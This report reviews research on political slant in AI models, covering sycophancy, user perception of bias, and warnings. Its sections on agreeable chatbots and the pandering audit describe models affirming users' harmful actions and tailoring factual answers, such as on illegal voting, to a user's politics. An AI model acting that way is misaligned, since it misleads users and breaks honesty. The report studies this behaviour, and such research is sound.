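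Grok is the most difficult case, because people's ratings of it conflict with one another and with the audits, which also disagree about which way it leans. In spring 2025, people rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. In the late-summer run, they rated Grok the furthest left of all, which surprised Hall, given Musk's hostility to "woke" AI. But in Stray and colleagues' study, Grok's default answer had the smallest approval gap of the five.

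A change in Grok itself is probably part of the explanation. Brookings's quizzes suggest that it changed, and Stray and colleagues used a newer version than Hall did. Another part is that left and right leans cancelled out across issues. A small approval gap can also mean that neither side likes an answer very much. Both sides gave Grok's answers an approval of about 0.6, and on 19 of the 20 issues another of the eight answers would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people directly about the direction of bias, so their respondents would not necessarily have rated an answer that disappointed both sides as neutral.

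### Edits that only simulated readers noticed

Many audits use language models as graders because blind ratings by thousands of people are expensive. Models can replace human raters only if their judgements resemble people's. Grimmer told Fox Business that the models in his study could write more neutral answers when told to, but could not assess bias the way the human participants did. Hall likewise reports that models' grades frequently differ from people's.

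Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, show how large the difference can be. They chose the ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, that conservatives had trusted least in a preliminary test. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotional words with milder ones but kept the argument the same. In one headline, Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism", and a "license" to discriminate became a "permission". Then 176 conservatives read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or softened form.

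The researchers also had o3-mini simulate each reader, giving it that person's age, gender, race, attitudes and familiarity with the topics, and asking it the same questions. The softened wording made these simulated readers see less bias against conservatives, by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and trust the headlines more. Real readers' perception of bias fell by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance, and their trust did not change significantly either. Five other OpenAI models simulating the same readers also predicted effects that did not occur.

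A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw both versions of each headline side by side, did notice the softer wording. They rated the softened version less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the other. People can apparently see differences in a direct comparison that they would miss if they read only one version. Participants in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also saw two answers at once, so they may have been more sensitive to slant than someone who asks one assistant one question.

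In a second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. For example, a headline might say that critics viewed an action as permitting discrimination, instead of stating that it did. This time the changes affected real readers. The 176 conservatives saw less bias (by 0.34 points), trusted the headlines more and thought them more complete. The 172 liberals, who might have resented a weaker version of their side's case, saw no more bias and trusted the headlines slightly more. The effect on simulated conservatives was again too large, with perceived bias falling by 0.96 points. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that the rewriting would backfire among liberals.

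The instructions for rewriting the headlines favoured a conservative style, so the new versions were not simply neutral. When other conservative readers checked them, they also judged 38% of the time that the rewriting had changed a factual claim. Some of the gain in trust may therefore come from changes to what the headlines said. Even so, the two experiments together suggest that readers respond more to how a text presents an issue than to its strongest words. A developer who tested a new model only with automated graders might remove a few loaded adjectives, see the bias score improve and wrongly assume that users would find the answers fairer.

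### Noticing slant when asked

People can notice slant when someone asks them to look for it. Users from both parties saw it in most companies' models, including slant that favoured their own side, and ratings improved when researchers told the models to be neutral. This weakens the claim that slant is too subtle for ordinary users to see. But it does not show that someone who asks about tariffs while planning a purchase will think about slant.

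Nor does an average from thousands of people show what any one of them would notice. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for an answer that favours Democrats, +1 for one that favours Republicans and 0 for one that favours neither. An average of −0.17, like o3's, could then arise if 35% of judgements were −1, 18% were +1 and 47% were 0:

(0.35 × −1) + (0.18 × 1) + (0.47 × 0) = −0.17

In this invented example, the average would correctly show a left lean even though about two-thirds of the individual judgements missed it. A large panel can detect a slant because its members' errors average out, but a single user has only her own impression.

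A user's impression of slant may also depend on which assistant she is using. Blind ratings exclude the effect of a product's reputation, which makes them better for measuring slant but worse for predicting what users will think. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Someone who has heard Musk promise a politically neutral Grok might judge its answer on the minimum wage more favorably than she would if she didn't know which assistant wrote it, and someone who distrusts Musk might judge it more harshly.

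## When slant goes unnoticed

Blind raters had two answers to compare and instructions to look for slant. Someone using an assistant usually has neither, and she may already have told it what she thinks. If she considers the answer's fairness at all, she will probably judge it against her own opinion.

### Agreement mistaken for impartiality

Users may think an assistant has no opinion when it shares theirs. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o, and three of the four groups discussed gun control. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm their views, another's had instructions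 to question those views and present other perspectives, and a third group's had no special instructions. The fourth group, a control, talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini.

Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls this a "bias blind spot" and describes the two kinds of chatbot as equally biased in opposite directions. This fits their instructions, but their answers may not have been equally one-sided. A chatbot can agree with someone in a few warm words, but to challenge them it usually has to give arguments, which are easier to recognise as partisan. Even so, people who called the agreeable chatbot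 unbiased were wrong, because it was instructed to take the user's side.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking with the agreeable chatbot also made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while talking with the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

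The third experiment tested separately two things that an agreeable chatbot does, praising the user's view and supplying facts that support it. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one. There was no such difference when the chatbots only praised or objected. People's enjoyment, however, depended mainly on the praise. A user who discounts flattery might therefore still be swayed by true facts that all favour her side.

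Democrats in the blind ratings recognised slant that favoured Democrats, but they were identifying which party an answer helped rather than judging whether it was fair. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the chatbot also replied to what each participant had just said, which made its agreement more personal than an anonymous answer's can be.

### Advice about quarrels

Some of the best evidence on how people react to agreeable assistants concerns personal quarrels rather than politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature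 onto a document. Another language model classified the answers.

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This sounds like an increase of about half, but it appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On general advice the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, which puts it at about 87%. On the Reddit posts it was 51%, where the human rate was zero by design, and on the harmful actions it was 47%. The average is

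(48 + 51 + 47) / 3 = 48.7

These rates count only answers that explicitly affirmed or declined to affirm the action. The median model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, or about 29%. Outright affirmation therefore made up less than 87% of all answers, though it was far more common than disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model in an eight-turn chat. Those who talked to the approving model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15%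 higher in quality. In the two experiments where every reply openly came from an AI, participants also trusted the approving model's integrity 6% to 9% more.

In their comments, participants often called the approving models "objective", "fair" or "honest". One experiment, with 801 people, also measured how objective they thought their adviser was. Approval made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, and these effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective. But the researchers did not control who saw the adviser as objective. The approval may have partly caused that belief, since people who are told they behaved well have a reason to think highly of whoever told them.

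Some participants in the same experiment were told that the reply came from a person. They trusted it more than those who knew it came from an AI, but the approval changed both groups' judgement by about the same amount. People can evidently trust a source less and still be influenced by it about as much.

The disapproving replies are a poor substitute for balanced ones. People who prefer approval to criticism might still prefer a balanced reply to either, and these experiments did not test that. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The same could happen in politics. If a man asks for help with a letter urging his senator to raise tariffs and the assistant writes it without comment, the assistant has only done what he asked, but he may conclude that a knowledgeable and impartial source found nothing wrong with his argument.

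### Two users, two fair-seeming answers

Assistants can take the user's side even when no researcher has instructed them to. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to confirm a user's hunch about film length, whether the user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured this tendency across 30 tasks by counting the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised for and against the option each participant initially favoured. On average, 62% of the considerations supported that option, and the share was above half in 28 of the 30 tasks. Some of this imbalance may be justified, since people often lean towards the better option to begin with.

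Suppose an assistant treats tariffs the same way. A supporter of higher tariffs gets an answer in which 62% of the considerations favour them, and an opponent gets one in which 38% do. An auditor who pools the two answers finds an average of

(62% + 38%) / 2 = 50%

and concludes that the assistant is perfectly balanced. The supporter and the opponent may agree with the auditor, because each got an answer that sounded reasonable. Yet neither of them received a balanced answer. If the assistant had favoured tariffs with everyone, the opponent would probably have complained. When it favours whoever is asking, nobody has a reason to complain, and the users will discover the difference only if they compare their answers.

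Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues looked for this kind of adaptation in *AI Pandering*, their audit of ChatGPT and Grok. They had a DeepSeek model play 15 users, one for each combination of five political identities, from the anti-establishment left to the populist right, and three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic). The simulated users argued for their views on immigration, elections and vaccines without ever stating their ideology. They ended each conversation with a codeword showing whether they thought they had won the assistant over or had given up. *AI Pandering* reports that the assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

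This range probably overstates how much the assistants yielded to the user. The model playing the user also judged whether it had won, and many of the views it defended were easy to accept. For example, a consistent assistant could agree with both the mainstream conservative, who believed that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, and the mainstream liberal, who believed that American elections are secure.

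A better test is a factual question worded the same for every user. After the conversations, the researchers asked each chatbot whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT unambiguously denied this in over 85% of replies to centrist and liberal users, but in only about 60% to 70% of replies to the most conservative users. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the most conservative users. The other replies tended to acknowledge "concerns" or "allegations" before saying investigations had found no evidence.

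The assistants hardly adapted their answers about vaccines. In the great majority of replies to every kind of user, both said that vaccines do not do more harm than good. ChatGPT also gave every user the same cause for global warming, and Grok's answer varied only slightly. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the assistants adapt where a question leaves room for hedging and an evasive reply would not count as outright misinformation. If so, users will find the adaptation hard to notice. A conservative and a liberal may both read that there is no evidence of large-scale illegal voting, and neither will find a false sentence in the answer, but they will differ in how seriously they think the assistant took the allegation.

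The assistants also recommended different news sources to different users, but ChatGPT suggested liberal and centrist outlets to a wide range of users, while Grok suggested conservative outlets, especially Fox News, to a wide range. Liberals who asked Grok and conservatives who asked ChatGPT would therefore be the most likely to see an outlet from the other side recommended, and to suspect a slant.

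Adaptation has been much weaker in real accounts. In the Princeton study, turning on ChatGPT's memory moved answers towards the user's party by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The two results are compatible because the simulated users argued for their views in the conversation, while the Princeton extension sent standard questions and relied on what the assistant remembered. People who argue with an assistant may get more tailored answers than people who only ask it questions, regardless of how much it knows about them.

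Models may also adapt more to one side than the other. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models accommodated conservatives more than liberals when the prompt stated the user's identity, possibly because many models' default answers already lean mildly left and have to shift further to please a conservative. In that case, conservatives who reveal their politics would see less of the slant that audits of default answers find, and would have less reason to object to it.

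### Why discounting the flattery is not enough

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a user who knows that an assistant aims to please her can only partly correct for this. The AI in the model knows more than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she will feel, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

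A steelworker who hopes that tariffs have saved jobs might ask an AI that has an incentive to please him. If he underestimates that incentive, he will mistake the slant for information and become too confident that tariffs have saved jobs. If he understands it, he can subtract the predictable part of the slant and avoid being misled. But he will still learn less than he could have from a franker source, because the AI will sound encouraging whether the evidence is strong or weak. Its answers therefore vary less with the evidence than they should, and discounting them cannot recover the information it left out.

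In this model, the distortion does the most damage when a person's hopes and beliefs differ. An encouraging answer changes little if the steelworker already believes that tariffs saved jobs, but it can change his mind if he hopes they did and suspects they did not. In the usual picture of an echo chamber, by contrast, the danger is greatest for people whose hopes and beliefs already agree. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get franker advice, so the users who most need information would get the least reliable advice. These results describe an idealised AI and depend on the assumption that it cares about users' feelings in the way the model specifies.

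### Opinions that move towards the model

So far, this report has described assistants that adapt to the user's views. In the two experiments in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the assistant's position was fixed and users changed their views. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They knew they were using an AI, but not that it might be biased. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to every message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*).

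One task covered four obscure topics on which few people have firm views. Conservatives usually support two of them, covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to leave) and unilateralism in foreign policy. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Participants gave their opinion on one topic from each pair, asked the model about it, and gave their opinion again. Most used the model like a search engine. Four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

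Fisher and colleagues report their results as coefficients from a logistic regression. The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio, which here compares the odds of a larger conservative shift among people who used a slanted model with the odds among people who used the neutral one. A ratio above 1 means the slanted model pushed opinion to the right, and a ratio below 1 means it pushed opinion to the left.

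| Topics usually supported by | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

Slanted models moved people of both parties, including those whose party the model opposed. All the insignificant results come from models that argued for a topic their own side supports. Republicans probably had little room to become more favourable to covenant marriage. On the liberal topics, the neutral model also moved both parties to the left, so the liberal model had little to add. The neutral model may have had an unintended slant, or people may tend to like a wildlife law once they learn what it does. A group that formed an opinion without talking to any model would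 have helped to separate these explanations.

In the other task, participants acted as a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their plan to the model, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the groups whose model opposed their party.

| Spending area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
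|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (not clearly different from zero) |

These are large changes after an average of about five messages. But the mayor's budget was imaginary, and 48% of participants in this task asked the model for its opinion. When a decision has no consequences, someone who asks for advice may simply take it. People would presumably be slower to abandon a position on abortion they had held for 20 years.

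### Who noticed, and whether it helped

Afterwards, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Of those who had used a slanted model, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, and the percentage was the same among Democrats and Republicans. That is a low rate for models with instructions as blunt as the one PsyPost quotes, and random answers would have been right about half the time. At most 54% had noticed the slant during the conversation, since the question itself will have made some of them suspicious.

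The participants who recognised the bias moved about as far as those who did not. Noticing may still help, however. The researchers could not randomly assign who would notice, and fewer than 200 people had used a slanted model, so the study could have missed a moderate protective effect. Some people may also have recognised the slant only after making their choices. The timing may matter, because *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people heard beforehand that it was biased.

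Knowing more about AI seemed to protect people slightly from the slant. About a third of the Democrats and nearly half of the Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. The views of Democrats who said this shifted significantly less on the conservative topics. The budget task showed only weak signs of a difference, for Democrats on veterans and for Republicans on public safety. With so many possible comparisons, a few such results could arise by chance, and people's ratings of their own expertise are a rough measure of what they know.

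The conversations suggest why the slant was easy to miss. A later OpenAI model's classification of the budget discussions showed no significant difference in the persuasion techniques that the three versions used. The neutral model appealed to values and authority about as often as the slanted ones. The versions differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative model talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about equity and the needs of vulnerable residents. A reader watching for loaded language or pressure would find as much of it in the neutral model's advice. To detect the slant, she would have to think of considerations that the slanted model had left out.

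This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that a one-sided choice of facts changed attitudes more than praise did. The minimum-wage answer gave three reasons for a rise and one against, so it could influence a reader in the same way.

Slant could be even harder to notice when a writing assistant suggests how to finish a user's sentences. She may accept a phrase to save typing, and her paragraph on tariffs then makes an argument she had not planned. Because she chose the words, she may regard the argument as her own. Fisher and colleagues, citing 2023 studies by Jakesch and by Wambsganss, report that such suggestions influenced users in some experiments but not in others.

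### Models that nobody told to take a side

The slant in these experiments came from researchers' instructions to the models. Companies sometimes give such instructions too, as when a business has a chatbot promote its cause. But most people use assistants whose slant, if any, is mild and unintended. A mild slant may influence users less, even though it is harder to notice.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering on each topic, participants either talked for three minutes to a model that leaned left or right on that topic, talked to a model instructed to present both sides, or talked to no model. Half of the left- and right-leaning conditions used a model instructed to argue its side. The other half used the same model,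 instructed only to stay on the topic and behave naturally. Participants did not know which version they had.

The models that argued a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than the models that behaved naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, with an estimated influence of −0.2 points and an odds ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). Before the experiment, the researchers had set about 1.56 as the smallest odds ratio they would consider meaningful, and the interval excludes an effect that large. A smaller effect is still possible, and it could matter if it reached millions of voters.

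After a natural conversation with a left- or right-leaning model, people held almost the same opinions as those who had talked to the balanced model or to none. This suggests that the two kinds of model did not both push people to the left, an effect that comparing them only with each other would have hidden.

A more likely explanation is that the natural conversations were not very slanted. Aldahoul and colleagues had chosen the models by their answers to survey questions that required a one-word verdict. In conversation, the models that behaved naturally ended on their expected side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the models told to argue. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether users can resist slant in ordinary answers.

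The amount of slant in ordinary answers depends on the model. In another part of the study, the researchers took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in its early years and put them to five newer models. Three AI judges, which were not told which model wrote each answer, classified between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a user who asks an ordinary political question will usually get an answer with little slant to notice.

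People who believed at the start that language models are neutral were not reliably easier to influence. They seemed to move slightly less towards the model's side than other participants in natural conversations, and slightly more when the model argued, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Participants moved less when the model opposed their party, contrary to the researchers' prediction and the pattern in an earlier pilot. They may have resisted without noticing any slant, because a Republican can reject an argument for gun control without thinking about who made it.

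An ordinary conversation with an AI model can change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Among the people who discussed American politics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, and opinions moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10.

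The results may differ from those of the previous study because Aldahoul and colleagues looked for movement towards the side a model favoured, while Hewitt and colleagues counted movement in any direction. Their conversations were also longer, at about ten minutes. A person who learns how a carbon tax works may become more or less favourable to it, whatever the model's leaning.

Hewitt and colleagues also compared the changes with those in four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss proposals in small groups. The proposals that gained support after talks with a model tended to be the ones that had gained support in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. This suggests that much of the influence came from information that people would also find persuasive in a fair discussion. Unlike the polls,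 however, the conversations with models did not bring participants' opinions closer together.

Unlike the mayors in the budget experiment, nearly half of these participants knew that the assistant had influenced them, and they had no obvious reason to mind. A user can know that an answer changed her view of tariffs without knowing whether a differently balanced answer would have changed it the other way.

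## How to match trust to slant on contested topics

A user who stopped trusting assistants altogether would avoid their slanted answers but also lose the balanced ones. People have trusted older kinds of automation both too much and too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions pilots who did not take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and a ship's crew who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. It also mentions some paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

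Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities justify and distrust is less, so someone who distrusts a good source is also badly calibrated.

Trust can also be too uniform. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. A user who trusts every answer to the same moderate degree has poor resolution, even if that degree is right on average. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust attaches to particular functions. A user with specific trust might accept what an assistant says about how tariffs affect prices but doubt its choice of arguments about whether to raise tariffs.

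### A test for remedies

Suppose a user relies on 90% of an assistant's balanced answers on contested topics and 85% of its slanted ones. Here is how two hypothetical remedies might change her behaviour.

| | Balanced answers she relies on | Slanted answers she relies on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| General warning | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Useful aid | 88% | 50% | 38 points |

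The warning makes her more suspicious of every answer but no better at telling the two kinds apart. Only the aid improves her calibration, mainly in the sense Lee and See call resolution.

The difference matters most when slanted answers are the minority. If 75 of every 100 answers are balanced, the warning makes her give up 15 balanced answers to avoid 5 slanted ones:

75 × (90% − 70%) = 15

25 × (85% − 65%) = 5

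With the aid, she loses only 1.5 balanced answers and avoids 8.75 slanted ones. If nearly all the answers were slanted, the warning would do more good than harm, but she still could not tell which few were balanced.

To apply this test, researchers have to sort answers by a stated criterion for slant and measure reliance on both kinds in the same experiment. The example also simplifies what users want, because someone preparing for a debate may have good reason to use a one-sided answer.

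### Warnings about bias

The common argument assumes that people rely on a source more when they see it as impartial. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that DiGiuseppe and Robison ran with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants discussed their belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

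Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. Another read an even-handed note that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read this too, along with facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats, and Democrats learned of the million dollars he gave to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. All of these facts were true, so anyone could make the same product look hostile to either party by choosing which ones to mention.

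On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no message and by 0.86 among those who had read the strongest one, so that message weakened ChatGPT's persuasion by 28%. The version without Altman weakened it by 23%, and the even-handed note had no detectable effect. Without a message, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the strongest one.

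People who had read the strongest message also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less (by 0.10). They stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more than the others.

Perceived slant can therefore reduce reliance, as the common argument requires, but the experiment showed this only for a source that people thought was against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell anyone that ChatGPT favoured their own party, and the note about bias in general had no effect. People may discount their opponents without giving impartial sources any special credit.

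The messages also helped people keep false beliefs, because ChatGPT was arguing for what economists consider true. Economists call all six beliefs misconceptions, though one of them, that trade deficits are bad, includes a value judgement. Even so, the messages reduced reliance on answers that were mostly reliable. The experiment cannot show whether they would have reduced reliance on misleading answers by more.

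In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a warning makes people less easily persuaded by one-sided answers. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no significant additional effect.

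General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. The warning therefore resembles the useful aid, because one-sided arguments lost influence while trust stayed about the same. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so we do not know whether people who read the warning would also have discounted a balanced answer. Orchinik and Rand call for more research on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

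Their general warning worked and DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed note did not, probably because the warning mentioned motives and manipulation, while the note described bias as a flaw that designers try to correct. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports this explanation. People who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI nearly all remembered the label, but they moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no label. Disclosing an intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

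Warnings seem much less effective when the chatbot agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot that took their side in a real quarrel. A banner that stayed above the conversation warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and another version added that this harms relationships.

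| Message | Change in the chatbot's influence | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI" (Ibrahim and colleagues) | None detected | None detected |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | None detected | Lower |
| It may have instructions to persuade you (Orchinik and Rand) | About half as much | None detected |
| It is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% to 28% less | Slightly lower |

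People who saw the sycophancy warning banners thought the chatbot was less objective, but they were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw no banner. The warnings could still have a small protective effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's influence comes partly from people feeling understood, which the banners did not change. They also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

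Whether the chatbot argues for or against the user's beliefs could explain much of this pattern. In the experiments where warnings worked, the chatbot usually argued against what participants believed, so they already had a reason to resist. Users have no such reason when a chatbot repeats their own opinions. If so, warnings help least with sycophancy, which is also the slant users are least likely to notice.

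Warnings also failed in an experiment with a writing assistant that suggested slanted text as people wrote. According to Scientific American, participants' views shifted towards those in the suggestions, and most did not think the suggestions were biased. Naaman, one of the researchers, said they had warned participants before and after the task and that "nothing helped".

### Assistants with an open leaning

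A company could address hidden slant by making it obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo tested two chatbots that checked political headlines. One searched only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Coloured badges showed each source's leaning. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 chose one. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after asking about it.

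| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Most participants recognised which way each chatbot leaned, but this made little difference to how much they followed it. The main exception was that their trust in true headlines politically distant from their own views rose less when the chatbot also seemed distant from those views.

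Participants were mostly sensible to ignore the chatbots' politics, because both chatbots had to consult fact-checking sites where possible and their verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time. Worryingly, participants followed wrong verdicts on true headlines as much as correct ones. They did better with false headlines, where a wrong verdict moved trust only a third to a little over half as far as a correct one. The researchers did not assign the errors at random, and the headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been hard for people to judge.

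Political match mattered less here than in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, possibly because participants had to infer the chatbot's leaning from a list of outlets such as The Guardian or Breitbart, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told people directly that ChatGPT might be biased against them. A verdict on a headline also challenges users less than three rounds of argument against something they believe. Neither chatbot had to decide a question of value that no fact-checker can settle, such as whether tariffs are worth their cost.

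*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of politically different versions of GPT-4o. People who used partisan assistants performed better, engaged more and made less biased judgements than those who used a neutral one. The benefit was greater when the assistant's views opposed the user's. Yet people trusted the partisan assistants too little, given how much they helped, and gave the neutral ones too much credit.

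In Lee and See's terms, participants distrusted the partisan assistants and overtrusted the neutral ones. The researchers suspect that a neutral assistant encourages people to stop thinking for themselves. Giving participants two assistants, one leaning to each side of their own view, closed the gap between how much the assistants helped and how much participants thought they helped. This is the most direct evidence that politically slanted assistants can improve the calibration of trust, though it comes from tasks that researchers could score, unlike most disagreements about abortion.

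A market in partisan assistants might not deliver this benefit, because people tend to choose the assistant that agrees with them. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users would be least likely to pick assistants with opposing views, which helped most in the GPT-4o trials.

### Balanced answers and opposing arguments

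A developer can also reduce the slant and leave users' trust alone. Suppose the share of balanced answers rises from 75% to 95%, and the user in the invented example still relies on 85% of the slanted ones. Out of every 100 answers, she now relies on about 4 slanted ones instead of 21:

25 × 85% = 21.25

5 × 85% = 4.25

She is no better at spotting slant, so the remedy doesn't narrow the gap. But her high trust is now closer to what the assistant warrants, which improves calibration in Lee and See's main sense.

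In tests of balanced answers on thousands of people, blind raters trusted answers from models with neutral instructions more than the same models' ordinary answers. Balance lowered approval only slightly on most issues, but a good deal on abortion. These tests measured what people thought of the answers but did not measure whether they relied on the right ones. A more balanced default could also make users less watchful, and they would then resist the few remaining slanted answers less. This is a realistic worry because people in the GPT-4o trials gave neutral assistants too much credit.

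An assistant could instead answer as usual and then add the strongest case against its own answer. After giving three reasons to raise the minimum wage and one reason not to, it might add that employers could raise prices or hire fewer inexperienced workers. This would address omitted arguments, the kind of slant that readers find hardest to see. This approach would suit questions of value better than settled questions of fact, such as who won the 2020 election.

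There is little evidence from users. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or stayed balanced. The share who changed their opinion was 59% with the disagreeing chatbot, 33% with the agreeing one and 31% with the balanced one. Opposing arguments evidently have an effect, but this doesn't show that they improve judgement, since some people may have dropped a well-founded view because the chatbot kept objecting to it.

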